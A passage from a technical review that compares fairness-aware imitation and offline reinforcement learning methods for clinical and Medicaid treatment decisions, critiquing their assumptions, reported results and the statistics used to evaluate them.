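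The two tables aren't directly comparable because the teams used different models to estimate the unknown scores patients would have had in another group. Wang and colleagues used a model with additive noise, and Zhang and colleagues used quantile mapping itself, so the estimates each team used for evaluation share assumptions with the method it proposed. This may partly explain why additive preprocessing beat deletion for ethnicity in the first table but not in the second.

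Simulated patients provide a cleaner test, because the simulation sets their true scores in both groups. In a simulation based on PowerED, Zhang and colleagues found that unfairness for education was 0.168 with deletion and 0.109 with quantile mapping. Quantile mapping also reduced unfairness for sex and age, but by less, and it was slightly worse than deletion for ethnicity (0.091 compared with 0.083). They also analysed real data on 1,565 medical interns who received weekly phone notifications meant to improve their mood. In that data, unfairness for sex was 0.07 with deletion and 0.05 or 0.06 with both kinds of preprocessing.

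Fairness seemed to lower the estimated policy value only slightly in PowerED, but so did choosing calls at random. Using fitted Q evaluation, a form of off-policy evaluation, Wang and colleagues estimated values of 56.93 to 57.11 for preprocessing, 56.87 to 57.29 for the policy that used the attribute, and 56.53 to 56.66 for a policy that chose calls at random. At a discount factor of 0.9, a value of 57 corresponds to an average reward of about 5.7 a week, so the largest advantage over random choice was about 0.07 points a week on the risk score. Zhang and colleagues found even smaller advantages. When choosing well matters so little, a method can give up useful information about patients without much effect on the estimated value. The loss could be much larger in intensive care.

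The random policy also had an unfairness score of exactly 0, and a policy that gave every patient the same automated call every week would score 0 too. A team should therefore report how often each group gets a counsellor as well as how often the decision depends on group.

### What the theory guarantees

Wang and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the difference between a patient's treatment probabilities in two groups is at most

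2^(α+1) ξ^α + 2^α (Lε)^α

Here ε is the largest error in the estimated states and rewards, ξ is the error in the learned Q-values, and L measures how sharply the learner's features change with the state. The number α is larger when near-ties between the two best treatments are rarer. Near-ties matter because a small error can change a recommendation only if two treatments look almost equally good. If α is 1, the bound is 4ξ + 2Lε, so halving both errors halves it.

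A second result bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of the best fair policy. The shortfall has three sources: errors in the estimated states and rewards, too little data, and stopping the learning algorithm too early. The bound is too loose to be useful for a dataset as small as PowerED. With 207 patients, 12 weeks, rewards of up to 7 and every unspecified constant set to 1, the part of the bound due to limited data alone is about 1,100, while no policy's value can exceed 70.

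Zhang and colleagues proved similar bounds for quantile mapping. They dropped the assumption that errors stay under the same limit every week, because each week's estimate builds on the last and errors may accumulate. Their bounds also tighten with more data, as long as the errors in the estimated states shrink.

These results cover only estimation errors. If the causal model is wrong, the program will use more data to estimate the wrong counterfactual states more precisely.

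### Cloning the preprocessed records

Neither paper tests imitation, but the theory shows what would happen at the first decision. In the vasopressor example, clinicians treated 60% of men and 40% of women, and 70% of the patients were men. Under the causal model, the first stacked state is statistically independent of sex. A clone trained on it can't use proxies, so the mixture formula gives every patient the population average:

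0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%

The same clone treated 57% of men and 46% of women when sex was deleted but proxies were left in. Preprocessing closes the rest of the gap, so that 54% of each group is treated, but that isn't necessarily the right rate. If 60% was right for everyone, women are still undertreated by 6 percentage points, and men now are too. Reinforcement learning could find from the rewards that more patients should get the drug. Cloning doesn't use rewards, so the averaging in step 5 doesn't affect it.

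At later decisions, the stacked state can again contain information about sex, because it reflects earlier treatments. In the example, men make up 78% of the patients who got the drug in the first window and 61% of those who didn't. Suppose clinicians repeat the same rates in the second window, and a patient's state shows whether they got the drug in the first. The clone then gives the drug to 55.6% of those who had it before and 52.2% of the others.

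If the clone made the first decision too, it would treat equal shares of men and women at both decisions. If it takes over from the clinicians after the first window, it treats 54.2% of men and 53.5% of women. This small gap doesn't violate counterfactual fairness, which holds past treatments fixed. Wang and colleagues describe a stricter version that also requires the same decision under any other sequence of past treatments, but it discards useful information about the patient's earlier treatment.

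A harder problem for clinical records is that the method assumes clinicians based their decisions only on recorded information. This holds in PowerED because an algorithm chose the calls that way, but doctors at the bedside respond to many things they never record.

Suppose doctors give women a vasopressor only when they look desperately ill, and the record doesn't capture how ill they look. Among treated patients with the same recorded state, women then have lactate levels 0.5 mmol/L higher than men in the next window. The program attributes this difference to sex and removes it. A treated woman with a lactate of 4.0 gets the same stacked value as a treated man with 3.5, although she is sicker. The preprocessing would hide the harm done to women by the doctors' higher threshold for treating them.

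The software library *PyCFRL* (2025) implements the additive method and calculates a policy's value and unfairness, but it requires every patient to have the same number of time steps, and sepsis patients' stays vary in length. Another problem is that the stacked state grows with the number of groups. Two sexes and five ethnic groups make ten combinations, so 45 features would become 450, and some combinations would have too few patients to estimate those features well.

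### What it means to change a patient's sex or race

Even a perfect estimate would not settle what the counterfactual means. In experiments on pain treatment, Hoffman and colleagues changed an invented patient's race but kept the symptoms the same, which made for a clear test of how clinicians respond to race. Counterfactual preprocessing also changes the patient's measurements, as if the patient had always belonged to the other group.

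If a female patient had been male from birth, she might have had a different body, job and medical history, and might never have developed sepsis. It is hard to say in what sense that man would be the same patient. The model assumes that he has the same noise terms, which are what remains of her measurements after the program accounts for her group, previous state and treatment. Nobody has shown that these terms represent what would have stayed the same about her.

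Race is also difficult to handle because it isn't a single characteristic that could change by itself. It involves ancestry, appearance, family history, where people live and how others treat them. A counterfactual that changes all of these removes almost every social difference between patients, while one that changes only skin colour should leave most of the differences in the record. The two would lead to different stacked states, and we can't determine from the data which change is relevant to fairness.

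The causal model also assumes that nothing else affects both a patient's group and their measurements, so it treats every average difference between groups as an effect of the group. Suppose the women in an intensive-care dataset are older on average than the men because of how the hospital admits patients. The program would remove the effects of age as if they were effects of sex, so an older woman with weak kidneys might get the same stacked state as a younger man with healthy ones. Adding age as a separate background variable would help, but the team can only adjust for admission differences it knows about.

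A team could avoid these puzzles by giving up the counterfactual reading. The method then becomes a rule that patients with the same standing within their own group should get the same treatment. This rule is clear, and it is reasonable when groups have equal needs but the measurements distort those needs, as when one group under-reports its pain. But if that group really has less pain, the rule gives its members more treatment than patients in other groups with equal pain.

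Creatinine, a waste product that doctors use to judge kidney function, comes largely from muscle, and men have more muscle on average. The same creatinine level can therefore indicate worse kidney function in a woman than in a man. Adjusting for sex is useful here, and a policy cloned from data with only the patient's sex deleted couldn't make the adjustment.

Body weight is different because the right dose depends on what the patient actually weighs. At 30 mL of fluid per kilogram, the 60 kg woman in the earlier example, who might have weighed 75 kg as a man, should get 1,800 mL. A 75 kg man who would have weighed 60 kg as a woman should get 2,250 mL. Both have the stacked weight (75, 60), so the policy has to treat them alike. If it gave each of them 2,025 mL as a compromise, she would get about 34 mL per kilogram and he would get 27.

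The team could exempt weight from the preprocessing so that the policy gets each patient's real weight, but the policy could then use weight as a proxy for sex in other decisions. A drug that works differently in men and women is even harder to accommodate, because exempting a measurement would not give the policy the information it needs. When fairness lowers the reward too much, Wang and colleagues suggest mixing the fair policy with one that uses the protected attribute. For a drug with a known sex difference, using the patient's sex openly for that decision would be simpler and safer.

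Before the data are preprocessed, clinicians should decide for each feature whether a group difference reflects a faulty measurement, a real medical need or an injustice, because the algorithm removes all three in the same way.

### Comparing hospitals instead of groups

*Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) introduces ICIL, which also filters patient data before a policy uses it, but is a true imitation method and doesn't require imagining patients in other groups. ICIL compares *environments*, such as hospitals. It assumes that clinicians everywhere respond to the same features of a patient, while other variables are associated with treatment only by accident and in ways that vary between environments. For example, patients with some irrelevant second illness might get a treatment more often at one hospital. A cloned policy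 that relied on that illness would make mistakes elsewhere.

ICIL trains neural networks to split each record into a shared part and a part specific to the hospital. The training has five aims:

- A classifier that tries to identify the hospital from the shared part should fail.
- The two parts together should predict the patient's next measurements.
- The two parts should contain as little of the same information as possible.
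- The policy, which sees only the shared part, should predict the clinicians' actions.
- The policy should avoid actions likely to lead to states that the clinicians' patients seldom reached, which limits compounding errors.

Bica and colleagues tested the method on decisions about mechanical ventilation in MIMIC-III. All the patients came from one hospital, so the team created three artificial environments of 2,000 patients each, two for training and one for testing. They added 20 misleading variables to the 52 hourly measurements. The added variables matched the clinician's action with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other, and 0.8 in the test environment.

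ICIL agreed with the clinicians in 85.5% of test decisions, compared with 78.3% for ordinary cloning and 79.4% for the best of the other methods. If the set-up was as described, a clone that relied on the added variables should have done very badly, because it would have learned to do the opposite of what they indicated. The ordinary clone's 78.3% suggests it didn't rely on them much. The test shows that ICIL can ignore some artificial distractions, but it includes no real differences between hospitals and no results by sex or ethnicity.

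ICIL's main weakness for fairness is that prejudice can be a real cause of treatment. Suppose two hospitals both give a vasopressor to 60% of men and 40% of equally ill women. Sex predicts treatment equally well in both, so by ICIL's standard it belongs in the shared part. Sex did influence these doctors, and ICIL is meant to capture whatever influences clinicians, including influences they should have resisted. Adding a third hospital with the same habit would only make sex look like a more reliable predictor.

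The clone could learn even a prejudice found at only one hospital. The classifier in the first aim receives patients' features but not their treatments. If 40% of the patients at each hospital are women, a patient's sex doesn't help predict the hospital, so this part of the training doesn't favor removing it. If the second hospital treated half of each sex and each hospital supplied the same number of patients, the clone would learn the average rates, 55% for men and 45% for women, and carry half of the first hospital's gap into the second.

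Bica and colleagues also tried adding *invariant risk minimisation* to ordinary cloning. This technique penalises a policy if a different one would predict the actions better in any single environment, so it should respond to differences in how hospitals treat women. In the ventilation test, it raised accuracy only from 78.3% to 79.1%. It also works only if at least one hospital treats women differently from the others, and it can't identify which hospital treats them correctly.

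## Improving on clinicians instead of copying them

Identifying which clinicians treat women correctly requires a standard other than their recorded choices. Researchers have tried the consensus of the clinicians' peers, scores that the policy has to beat, and patients' outcomes. Any of these standards can also be prejudiced, and the methods that depart furthest from clinicians' practice need the most data.

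### Dropping the worst demonstrations

The smallest step away from imitation is to discard records of poor care and learn from the rest. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) tried this on 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, all from MIMIC-IV. For each condition, they sorted patients' vital signs and laboratory values into 200 states. The possible actions for low blood pressure were a vasopressor, a single large dose of epinephrine, both or neither. For sepsis, they were ventilation, steroids, antibiotics, drugs that act on the blood vessels, or no treatment.

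The method has four steps:

1. Infer a reward for each state from all the records, using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.
2. For each decision, calculate how much expected reward the clinician gave up by not choosing the best action. If the best action leads to an expected reward of 0.30 and the clinician's to 0.20, the shortfall is 0.10.
3. Average the shortfalls over each patient's stay and rank the stays.
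4. Discard the worst half of the stays and infer the reward again from the others.

The team discarded whole stays because they expected a stay with a few poor decisions to contain others the method had missed. They also tried keeping 20% or 80% of the stays and reported similar trends.

The "best" action in step 2 is the one that scores highest on a reward inferred from the clinicians themselves, so it reflects their consensus, not patients' outcomes. The discarded stays were not significantly more likely than the others to end in death in hospital (p = 0.29 for low blood pressure and 0.51 for sepsis). Bovenzi and colleagues reply that death is a crude measure of care and suggest looking at recovery of normal vital signs or length of stay. Until someone does, there is little evidence that the discarded care was worse rather than just unusual.

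The inferred reward is also hard to interpret medically. After pruning, patients in the 25 best sepsis states were breathing 100% oxygen on average, which doctors normally reserve for severe lung failure. The average in the 25 worst states was 94%, so these high averages may be partly due to how the team filled in missing values.

The team then compared the care each group had received with the relearned consensus. Among patients with low blood pressure, care fell short of the consensus by 0.0098 more for Black patients than for White patients (p = 0.026). The reward for a state can range from −1 to 1. The shortfall was also larger for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, than for those on Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65, and larger for single patients than for married ones. Bovenzi and colleagues conclude that Black patients would benefit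 more than White patients from consensus treatment.

They found no significant differences between groups in sepsis, perhaps because clearer guidelines leave doctors less room for judgement. These findings need some caution because the differences are small and the paper reports them inconsistently. Its introduction places the racial difference in sepsis. Its text reports a significant difference by insurance but none by language, while its summary table shows a significant difference by language but none by insurance.

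### When the consensus is prejudiced

Pruning can remove a prejudice, leave it in place or make it worse. In the earlier vasopressor example, clinicians treat 60% of men and 40% of equally ill women. Suppose a simple version of pruning discards every decision that differs from the majority decision in the same state.

| State and patient mix | Decisions discarded | Men treated afterwards | Women treated afterwards |
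|---|---|---|---|
| Sex left out, 70% men | Not treating | 100% | 100% |
| Sex left out, 70% women | Treating | 0% | 0% |
| Sex included | Not treating men, treating women | 100% | 0% |

In the first row, 54% of all patients got the drug, so withholding it counts as a deviation and the undertreatment of women disappears. In the second row, only 46% got it, so the consensus is to withhold it from everyone. The last row is the worst because pruning throws out the decisions of the clinicians who gave women the drug.

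The patient states in Bovenzi and colleagues' method include neither sex nor race. About 86% of their patients with low blood pressure were White, so the consensus mostly reflects how doctors treat White patients. If those doctors undertreated Black patients, the undertreatment should have shown up as deviation from the consensus, and the method should have discarded Black patients' stays more often. It didn't discard them significantly more often, but only 349 patients were Black. With half of all stays discarded, a racial gap of less than about 6 percentage points wouldn't have been statistically significant. The only significant difference in discard rates was a higher rate for Hispanic patients with sepsis.

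Pruning away decisions that depart from the consensus can't remove errors that all doctors share. If every doctor trusts an oximeter that reads too high for Black patients, the consensus includes the mistake. Pruning can also discard sound care, because a doctor may depart from the consensus for a good reason that isn't in the record. Patients from a small group with unusual medical needs are especially likely to lose out this way.

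Because the first reward comes from flawed records, Bovenzi and colleagues suggest repeating the process from several random starting points and discarding only the stays that rank low every time. That should reduce accidental errors, but it would not remove a prejudice shared across the records.

### Beating the clinicians on every measure

A team can try to outperform all the clinicians instead of choosing which ones to follow. *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) starts from the difficulty of deciding how much accuracy to give up for fairness. People who disagree about that trade-off should still prefer a classifier that is both more accurate and fairer than the human decision-makers. In the paper, a classifier is *γ-superhuman* if, with probability at least γ, it does at least as well as a human decision-maker on every measure.

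Training minimises *subdominance*, which measures how far the classifier is from beating a decision-maker by a comfortable margin. For a measure k on which lower scores are better, it is

max(0, αₖ · (classifier's score − human's score) + 1)

The program sums this over the measures and averages it over the decision-makers. The result is zero when the classifier outperforms the decision-makers by at least 1/αₖ on every measure. Training also sets each αₖ.

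Suppose a clinician has an error rate of 20% and a treatment gap between men and women of 10 percentage points. If α is 20 for both measures, the margin is 5 points.

| Policy | Error | Gap in points | Subdominance for error | Subdominance for gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 12% | 14 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| C | 14% | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Policy A does better than the clinician on both measures, but its error isn't lower by the full margin. Policy B is the most accurate but scores worst, because accuracy beyond the margin doesn't improve the score. In penalised cloning, by contrast, a low enough loss can outweigh a wide gap.

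The experiments used synthetic "human" decisions and involved no clinicians or patients. Memarrast and colleagues used two standard datasets, one on income and one on whether criminal defendants reoffend. For each, they produced 50 sets of decisions by training existing fair classifiers on random parts of the data. In some tests they first flipped 20% of the labels and group memberships. They measured prediction error and three fairness gaps, for demographic parity, equalised odds and a form of calibration.

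Their classifier beat between 96% and 100% of the synthetic decision-makers on all four measures, while the best alternative method in each test beat between 42% and 100%. On the noisy income data, the classifier beat every decision-maker despite a calibration gap of nearly 18 percentage points, because their gaps were even larger.

The standard here is the clinicians' own scores, so it falls as they become more prejudiced. If every clinician's treatment gap were between 15 and 25 points, a policy with a gap of 12 could count as superhuman. Memarrast and colleagues say their method assumes that decisions are well-intentioned with some noise, and that if they aren't, it might beat the decision-makers without being adequately fair. Random label flips imitate noise reasonably well but not prejudice, which pushes decisions in the same direction each time.

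Calculating the error rate also requires knowing the right answer for each case. The income data include the right answers, but treatment records usually don't. If a team used the clinicians' actions as the right answers, every clinician would have an error rate of zero and no policy could do better.

Subdominance also works for sequences of decisions, its original use. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train a policy directly, without first estimating a reward. The method compares trajectories on several measures, each added up over the whole trajectory, where lower is better. In a simulated lunar landing, for instance, these include the craft's distance from the landing pad and how fast it turns. A policy that beats a demonstration on every measure should be acceptable to the demonstrator, however much weight that person gives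 to each. A sepsis team could use hours in shock and total SOFA points. However, training requires repeatedly running the unfinished policy, which isn't possible with patients, and the paper doesn't test fairness.

### Learning from outcomes

Patients' outcomes can show that clinicians were wrong even when they all agreed. Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, use outcomes in FairPol, a method for learning a single yes-or-no decision from records that may contain discrimination. For a single decision, the value of a policy is

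V(π) = E[π · Y(1) + (1 − π) · Y(0)]

where π is a person's chance of treatment under the policy, and Y(1) and Y(0) are the person's outcomes with and without treatment. FairPol offers three fairness requirements:

- *Action fairness* is demographic parity, as before.
- *Envy-free fairness* limits the difference in value between groups.
- *Max-min fairness* makes the value for the worse-off group as high as possible.

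In the first of two training stages, a neural network compresses each person's data, excluding the sensitive attribute, into a few numbers. A second network predicts the outcome from these numbers, and a third predicts the person's sex from them. Training adjusts the first network so that the second predicts the outcome well and the third predicts sex no better than chance.

In the second stage, a policy that has access only to the compressed numbers learns to maximise one of these objectives:

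| Requirement | Objective |
|---|---|
| Action fairness alone | V |
| Action fairness and envy-free fairness | V − λ · \|V_men − V_women\| |
| Action fairness and max-min fairness | the smaller of V_men and V_women |

The program estimates V from a model of outcomes, then corrects the estimate using each person's actual outcome and how likely their recorded treatment was.

Frauen and colleagues proved that requiring max-min fairness makes no difference if the policy can use the sensitive attribute freely. Such a policy can give each group the treatment that suits it best, so the policy with the highest overall value also does the best possible for the worse-off group. The requirement matters only when the policy has to treat the groups alike.

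Treating them alike can be costly, as a simulation of lending decisions in the same paper shows. The values below are in arbitrary units.

| Policy | Value for group 0 | Value for group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy that can use the attribute | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Action fairness alone | 0.02 | 1.43 |
| Action fairness and envy-free fairness | 0.34 | 1.09 |
| Action fairness and max-min fairness | 0.73 | 0.73 |

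Action fairness alone removed nearly all of group 0's benefit and barely reduced group 1's. Adding max-min fairness restored group 0's value but halved group 1's. The paper states that the max-min policy did better for the worse-off group than the unrestricted policy, but that group's value was 0.73 under the max-min policy and 0.74 under the unrestricted one. If using the attribute is lawful and medically reasonable, choosing the max-min policy would be levelling down, because the unrestricted policy is at least as good for group 0 and much better for group 1.

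Frauen and colleagues (2024) tested FairPol on real data from a 2008 Oregon lottery that offered Medicaid to uninsured adults with low incomes. The final version of their paper has data on 24,646 people. The decision was whether a person should have Medicaid, and the outcome was their own spending on medical care over six months. The values in the table are estimates, and higher is better.

| Policy | Value for men | Value for women | Correlation between sex and recommendation |
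|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.101 | 0.165 | 0.129 |
| Action fairness alone | 0.093 | 0.160 | 0.015 |
| With envy-free fairness | 0.093 | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| With max-min fairness | 0.100 | 0.157 | 0.057 |

FairPol weakened the link between sex and the recommendation but slightly reduced value. The evidence for the other two requirements is weaker. Adding the envy-free penalty left the gap in value the same as with action fairness alone. Max-min fairness raised the men's value from 0.093 to 0.100, but that increase is little more than one standard error over five runs.

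The lottery randomised only the offer of insurance, but the treatment in the analysis was signing up, which people chose for themselves. The estimates therefore rely on six recorded characteristics, including sex, age and past emergency visits, to account for differences between people who signed up and people who didn't.

The paper's guarantees also weaken when a group is small. For max-min fairness, the main factor in the error bound is ten times as large if the smallest group makes up 5% of the data instead of 50%. FairPol handles only one decision per person, and Frauen and colleagues leave treatment over time to future work. They recommend action fairness mainly where going untreated causes no immediate harm, so it would not suit deciding whether to give a vasopressor to a patient in shock.

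### Safety thresholds in a Medicaid programme

The most direct fairness tests of outcome-based methods for sequences of decisions have taken place outside hospitals. FG-FARL, which sets a separate safety limit for each group, comes from Waymark, a US company that runs programmes in which care teams help Medicaid members with medical and social problems. Basu and colleagues all list Waymark as an affiliation, and the company could benefit from favourable results.

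The full name of FG-FARL includes "reinforcement learning", but the policy is closer to a clone:

1. A model estimates the probability of an adverse event from a member's current record.
2. Each group gets its own risk threshold. In *coverage mode*, the threshold is the group's 90th percentile, so about 90% of each group's records count as safe. In *harm mode*, it is the highest threshold that keeps the rate of adverse events among safe records below a cap.
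3. A classifier learns to predict which of nine actions the care team took, using only the safe records.

The third step is behavioural cloning on the records that the risk filter keeps. The risk model scores the member's situation without considering the action taken, so the filter removes high-risk members' records rather than harmful decisions. The clone then can't learn from how care teams helped the people most likely to end up in hospital.

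FG-FARL and the cloning methods were indistinguishable in estimated value. FG-FARL's estimate was −0.165941, compared with −0.165938 for ordinary cloning. A second estimation method gave −0.157 for FG-FARL (95% confidence interval −0.171 to −0.144) and −0.158 (−0.172 to −0.143) for a clone that gave more weight to groups with fewer safe records.

In coverage mode, the share of records counted as safe ranged only from 87.5% to 88.1% across racial groups. Basu and colleagues conclude that FG-FARL improves fairness, but they don't tabulate this range for a single shared threshold, so readers can't tell how much the separate thresholds helped. Estimated values still differed widely by race, from −0.123 for Black members to −0.206 for members classed as "other", and the reweighted clone had the same two values.

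Harm mode capped risk at roughly 3%, which is 2 percentage points above a baseline rate of about 1.1%. *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management*, a companion study by Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025), found adverse events after only 1.8% of all decisions in the company's data. The cap therefore excluded almost no one, and more than 99% of every racial group's records counted as safe.

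The companion study also helps explain why the methods tie. Its behavioural clone predicted the care team's action correctly 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing among nine equally common actions. FG-FARL's policy seems to use hardly any information about members either. According to its published coefficients, a change of one standard deviation in age, time or previous reward alters the odds of an action by less than half a percent. A policy that recommends almost the same mix of actions for everyone will treat groups alike, but it does little to help care teams decide what a particular person needs.

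### A larger departure from practice

Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*, report a much larger effect. Their study was also set in Waymark's programmes and included authors from the company. They applied SARSA, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from the state, action, reward, next state and next action, to data on 3,175 members in Virginia and Washington. The actions included help with housing, food, transport, mental health, substance use and chronic illness.

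The reward subtracted points for emergency visits and hospital stays. It added points when a member's risk score fell and when the action matched the member's main area of risk. A separate neural network predicted outcomes for the 318 members in the test set under the SARSA policy and under the care teams' decisions.

| | SARSA policy | Care teams |
|---|---|---|
| Members with an acute event | 46% | 58% |
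| Disparity by gender | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Disparity by race and ethnicity | 5.6% | 8.9% |

The difference in acute events was 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 21.8). No member received care under the SARSA policy. The paper describes the disparities both as gaps in event rates and as equalised-odds gaps, which are different measures. The racial comparison involves very few people, since a tenth of the cohort would include about 38 Black members, 16 Hispanic members and three Asian members.

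The study used SARSA partly because it should keep recommendations close to existing practice, but the resulting recommendations were very different. SARSA recommended support for substance use in 26% of cases, while care teams had chosen it in less than 0.1%. It recommended mental health support in 4% of cases and food assistance in 1%, compared with 34% and 9% for care teams.

After reviewing members' charts, the team argued that the policy had detected substance use underlying symptoms of anxiety and depression. That may be right for some members, but the log contains almost no examples of what happens after members receive support for substance use, so the predicted benefit of more than a quarter of the recommendations is largely extrapolation. The fairness figures depend on the same predictions.

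### When outcomes reflect access to care

FairPol and the Medicaid methods replace the clinician's judgement with a recorded outcome, which can be biased too. Spending can understate need, as it did in the commercial risk algorithm described earlier. Suppose the reward is lower spending. One uninsured person pays $400 to see a doctor, while another with the same illness can't afford to go. Insurance then appears to save the first person $400 and do nothing for the second, who needs it more.

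The Oregon policies may have this problem. They were less likely to recommend Medicaid for people with few past emergency visits. Frauen and colleagues consider this reasonable because such people are less likely to run up medical debt. But some of these people may have stayed away from emergency departments because they had no insurance.

Emergency visits and hospital stays, the adverse events in Waymark's data, also depend on access to care. Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 100 people and 20 health crises a year. People in group A go to hospital in 80% of crises, while those in group B, who live further away, go in 50%. A programme of home visits would halve the number of crises in either group.

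| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Crises without the programme | 20 | 20 |
| Hospital visits without the programme | 16 | 10 |
| Crises prevented by the programme | 10 | 10 |
| Hospital visits prevented by the programme | 8 | 5 |

If there is money for home visits to only one group, a policy that minimises hospital visits will choose group A, even though both groups would benefit equally. Adding a max-min fairness requirement based on the same outcome doesn't help, because group A appears worse off and so still gets the home visits.

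In the companion study's records, Black members had the best average return (−0.150), compared with −0.177 for White members and −0.218 for members classed as "other". Black members may have had fewer crises, or they may have gone to hospital for a smaller share of them, and the returns alone don't show which. Another flaw is that the analysis counted members of unknown sex as men.

Extra terms in a reward can also introduce bias. The SARSA reward gives a bonus when the action matches the member's main recorded risk. If staff under-record pain or depression in one group, the bonus steers help for those problems towards other groups.

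A team that knows how often each group's crises lead to a hospital visit can correct for the difference. In the example, dividing each group's visits by its rate gives 16/0.8 = 20 and 10/0.5 = 20. The rates have to come from outside the hospital data, for example from a survey that asks about crises for which people didn't seek care. Deaths are harder to miss than hospital visits, but they are rarer, so learning from them takes more patients.

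### How far to depart from clinicians' practice

Penalised cloning is still the better choice when an audit gives good reason to think a gap is unwarranted, the groups have similar needs, and the data provide little evidence about what each treatment achieves. It changes how often groups get treatments that clinicians already use. Its main weakness is that it pulls each group's treatment rate towards the average, even if the right rate for that group is different.

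Pruning can do better when only a minority of clinicians are prejudiced and the rest treat patients well. The team should leave the sensitive attribute out of the state and check which groups' records the method discards. Subdominance suits decisions that can later be checked reliably, such as a diagnosis that a later test confirms. It also needs several well-intentioned decision-makers to outperform. FairPol is the strongest option for a one-off decision if both choices are common in every group and the outcome means the same thing for everyone. Its estimates would be most convincing if the treatment had been assigned at random. The published results give no reason to prefer FG-FARL to a clone, though a hospital could use its thresholds to decide which patients to leave entirely to staff.

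Learning from outcomes takes a lot of data. Suppose a drug lowers women's risk of death from 10% to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a study needs about 3,200 women who got the drug and 3,200 comparable women who didn't. Liu's sepsis cohort has 8,684 women, so evaluating a single yes-or-no decision would require about three-quarters of them. A policy that chooses among 25 dose combinations thirteen times per patient has far too few comparable cases for most of its choices.

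Before departing from clinicians' practice, a team can count how often clinicians chose each action for similar patients in each group. Raising women's vasopressor rate from 40% to 60% passes this check because the log includes many women who got the drug and many who didn't. But clinicians provided substance use support too rarely, under 0.1% of the time, for an increase to 26% to pass. Where an action is that rare, the team should keep to the clinicians' practice until a trial provides better evidence.

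## Testing a fair policy on clinical records

Before a trial, a team can judge a fair policy only from the records of patients whom clinicians treated without it. Researchers developed the usual tests for policies that copy clinicians or maximise a reward. Fair imitation copies most decisions but deliberately changes some, so several of these tests give misleading results for it.

### Agreement with the clinicians

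Action match, the share of recorded decisions in which the policy picks what the clinician picked, is the easiest test to run, but it counts every correction of a prejudiced decision as an error. Suppose 44% of all decisions are about women, and prejudice affected 10% of those. A policy that corrected all of the prejudiced decisions and copied the rest would score 95.6%, while one that copied every decision would score 100%.

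*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026), which tests policies on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, adds two finer measures of agreement: the probability that the policy gives to the clinician's action, and the divergence between the policy's probabilities and the clinicians'. A policy that perfectly corrected the clinicians' prejudice would score worse on both measures too.

A paper should report the match by sex and also which way the policy disagrees with clinicians. The corrected policy matches 100% of decisions about men and 90% of those about women, so a reader could wrongly conclude that it works less well for women. The table shows three policies that each match 90% of clinicians' 1,000 decisions about women, 400 of which were to treat.

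| Policy | Treatments added | Treatments withheld | Women treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| B | 0 | 100 | 30% |
| C | 50 | 50 | 40% |

If women were undertreated, only policy A helps them. Because there are 25 dose combinations, the paper should also report how far each policy's doses are from the clinician's. A policy that is one dose level off differs much less from the clinician than one that gives nothing to a patient in shock.

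A high match can also hide dangerous copying. When a patient is dying, doctors and family may agree to stop the vasopressor. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) warns that a program can wrongly learn that this is the right response to a worsening patient, and that standard error measures don't detect the mistake. In the Swedish registry, doctors limited life support more often and earlier for women, so a policy that copied this pattern could do more harm to women. A simple check is to give the policy invented patients who are getting sicker and see whether it reduces their treatment.

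### How precisely a test set can measure a gap

The next test compares the policy's treatment rates for men and women. Its precision depends on the number of patients in the smaller group. A 20% test set from Liu's sepsis cohort has about 3,917 patients and 375 deaths. If men and women died at the same rate, about 166 of those deaths were among women.

For a treatment rate p near 50%, the 95% interval around a gap is roughly

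± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients in the two groups. The last column of the table gives the true gap that a test would have an 80% chance of detecting.

| Comparison | Group sizes | 95% interval | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men, all test patients | 1,737 and 2,180 | ±3 points | 5 points |
| Women and men who died | 166 and 209 | ±10 points | 15 points |
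| A 5% minority and everyone else | 196 and 3,721 | ±7 points | 10 points |
| The same, among those who died | 19 and 356 | ±23 points | 33 points |

Death is a poor indicator of who needed treatment, but the same arithmetic applies to any outcome that is about as common. If a policy's measured gap in the second row were zero, its true gap could still be 10 points in either direction. Finding no significant difference in a test set of this size is therefore weak evidence that a policy is fair.

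Counting decisions instead of patients makes the interval look much narrower than it is. The 166 women have about thirteen rows each, or 2,158 decisions, and a formula that treated them as independent would give an interval of about ±3 points. But a woman in shock at noon is usually still very ill at four o'clock, and the policy is likely to recommend similar treatment both times. If the correlation between two decisions about the same patient is ρ, then m decisions carry as much information as

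m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, thirteen decisions are worth 1.9, and no number of further decisions would bring the total to two. The honest interval is then about ±7.5 points. A team can avoid the error by resampling whole patients when it calculates an interval, which is what Basu and colleagues did with their Medicaid members.

Combinations of groups are even harder to test. Al Noman and Hashem divided their MIMIC-IV test patients by ethnicity, sex and insurance, which gave 30 groups of between 9 and 817 patients. The median group had about 45 patients and five deaths. Their model correctly predicted 17 of 18 deaths among Black women on Medicare but only two of five among Black women in the "other" insurance category. This difference is not visible in the overall figure for Black patients, 80.5%.

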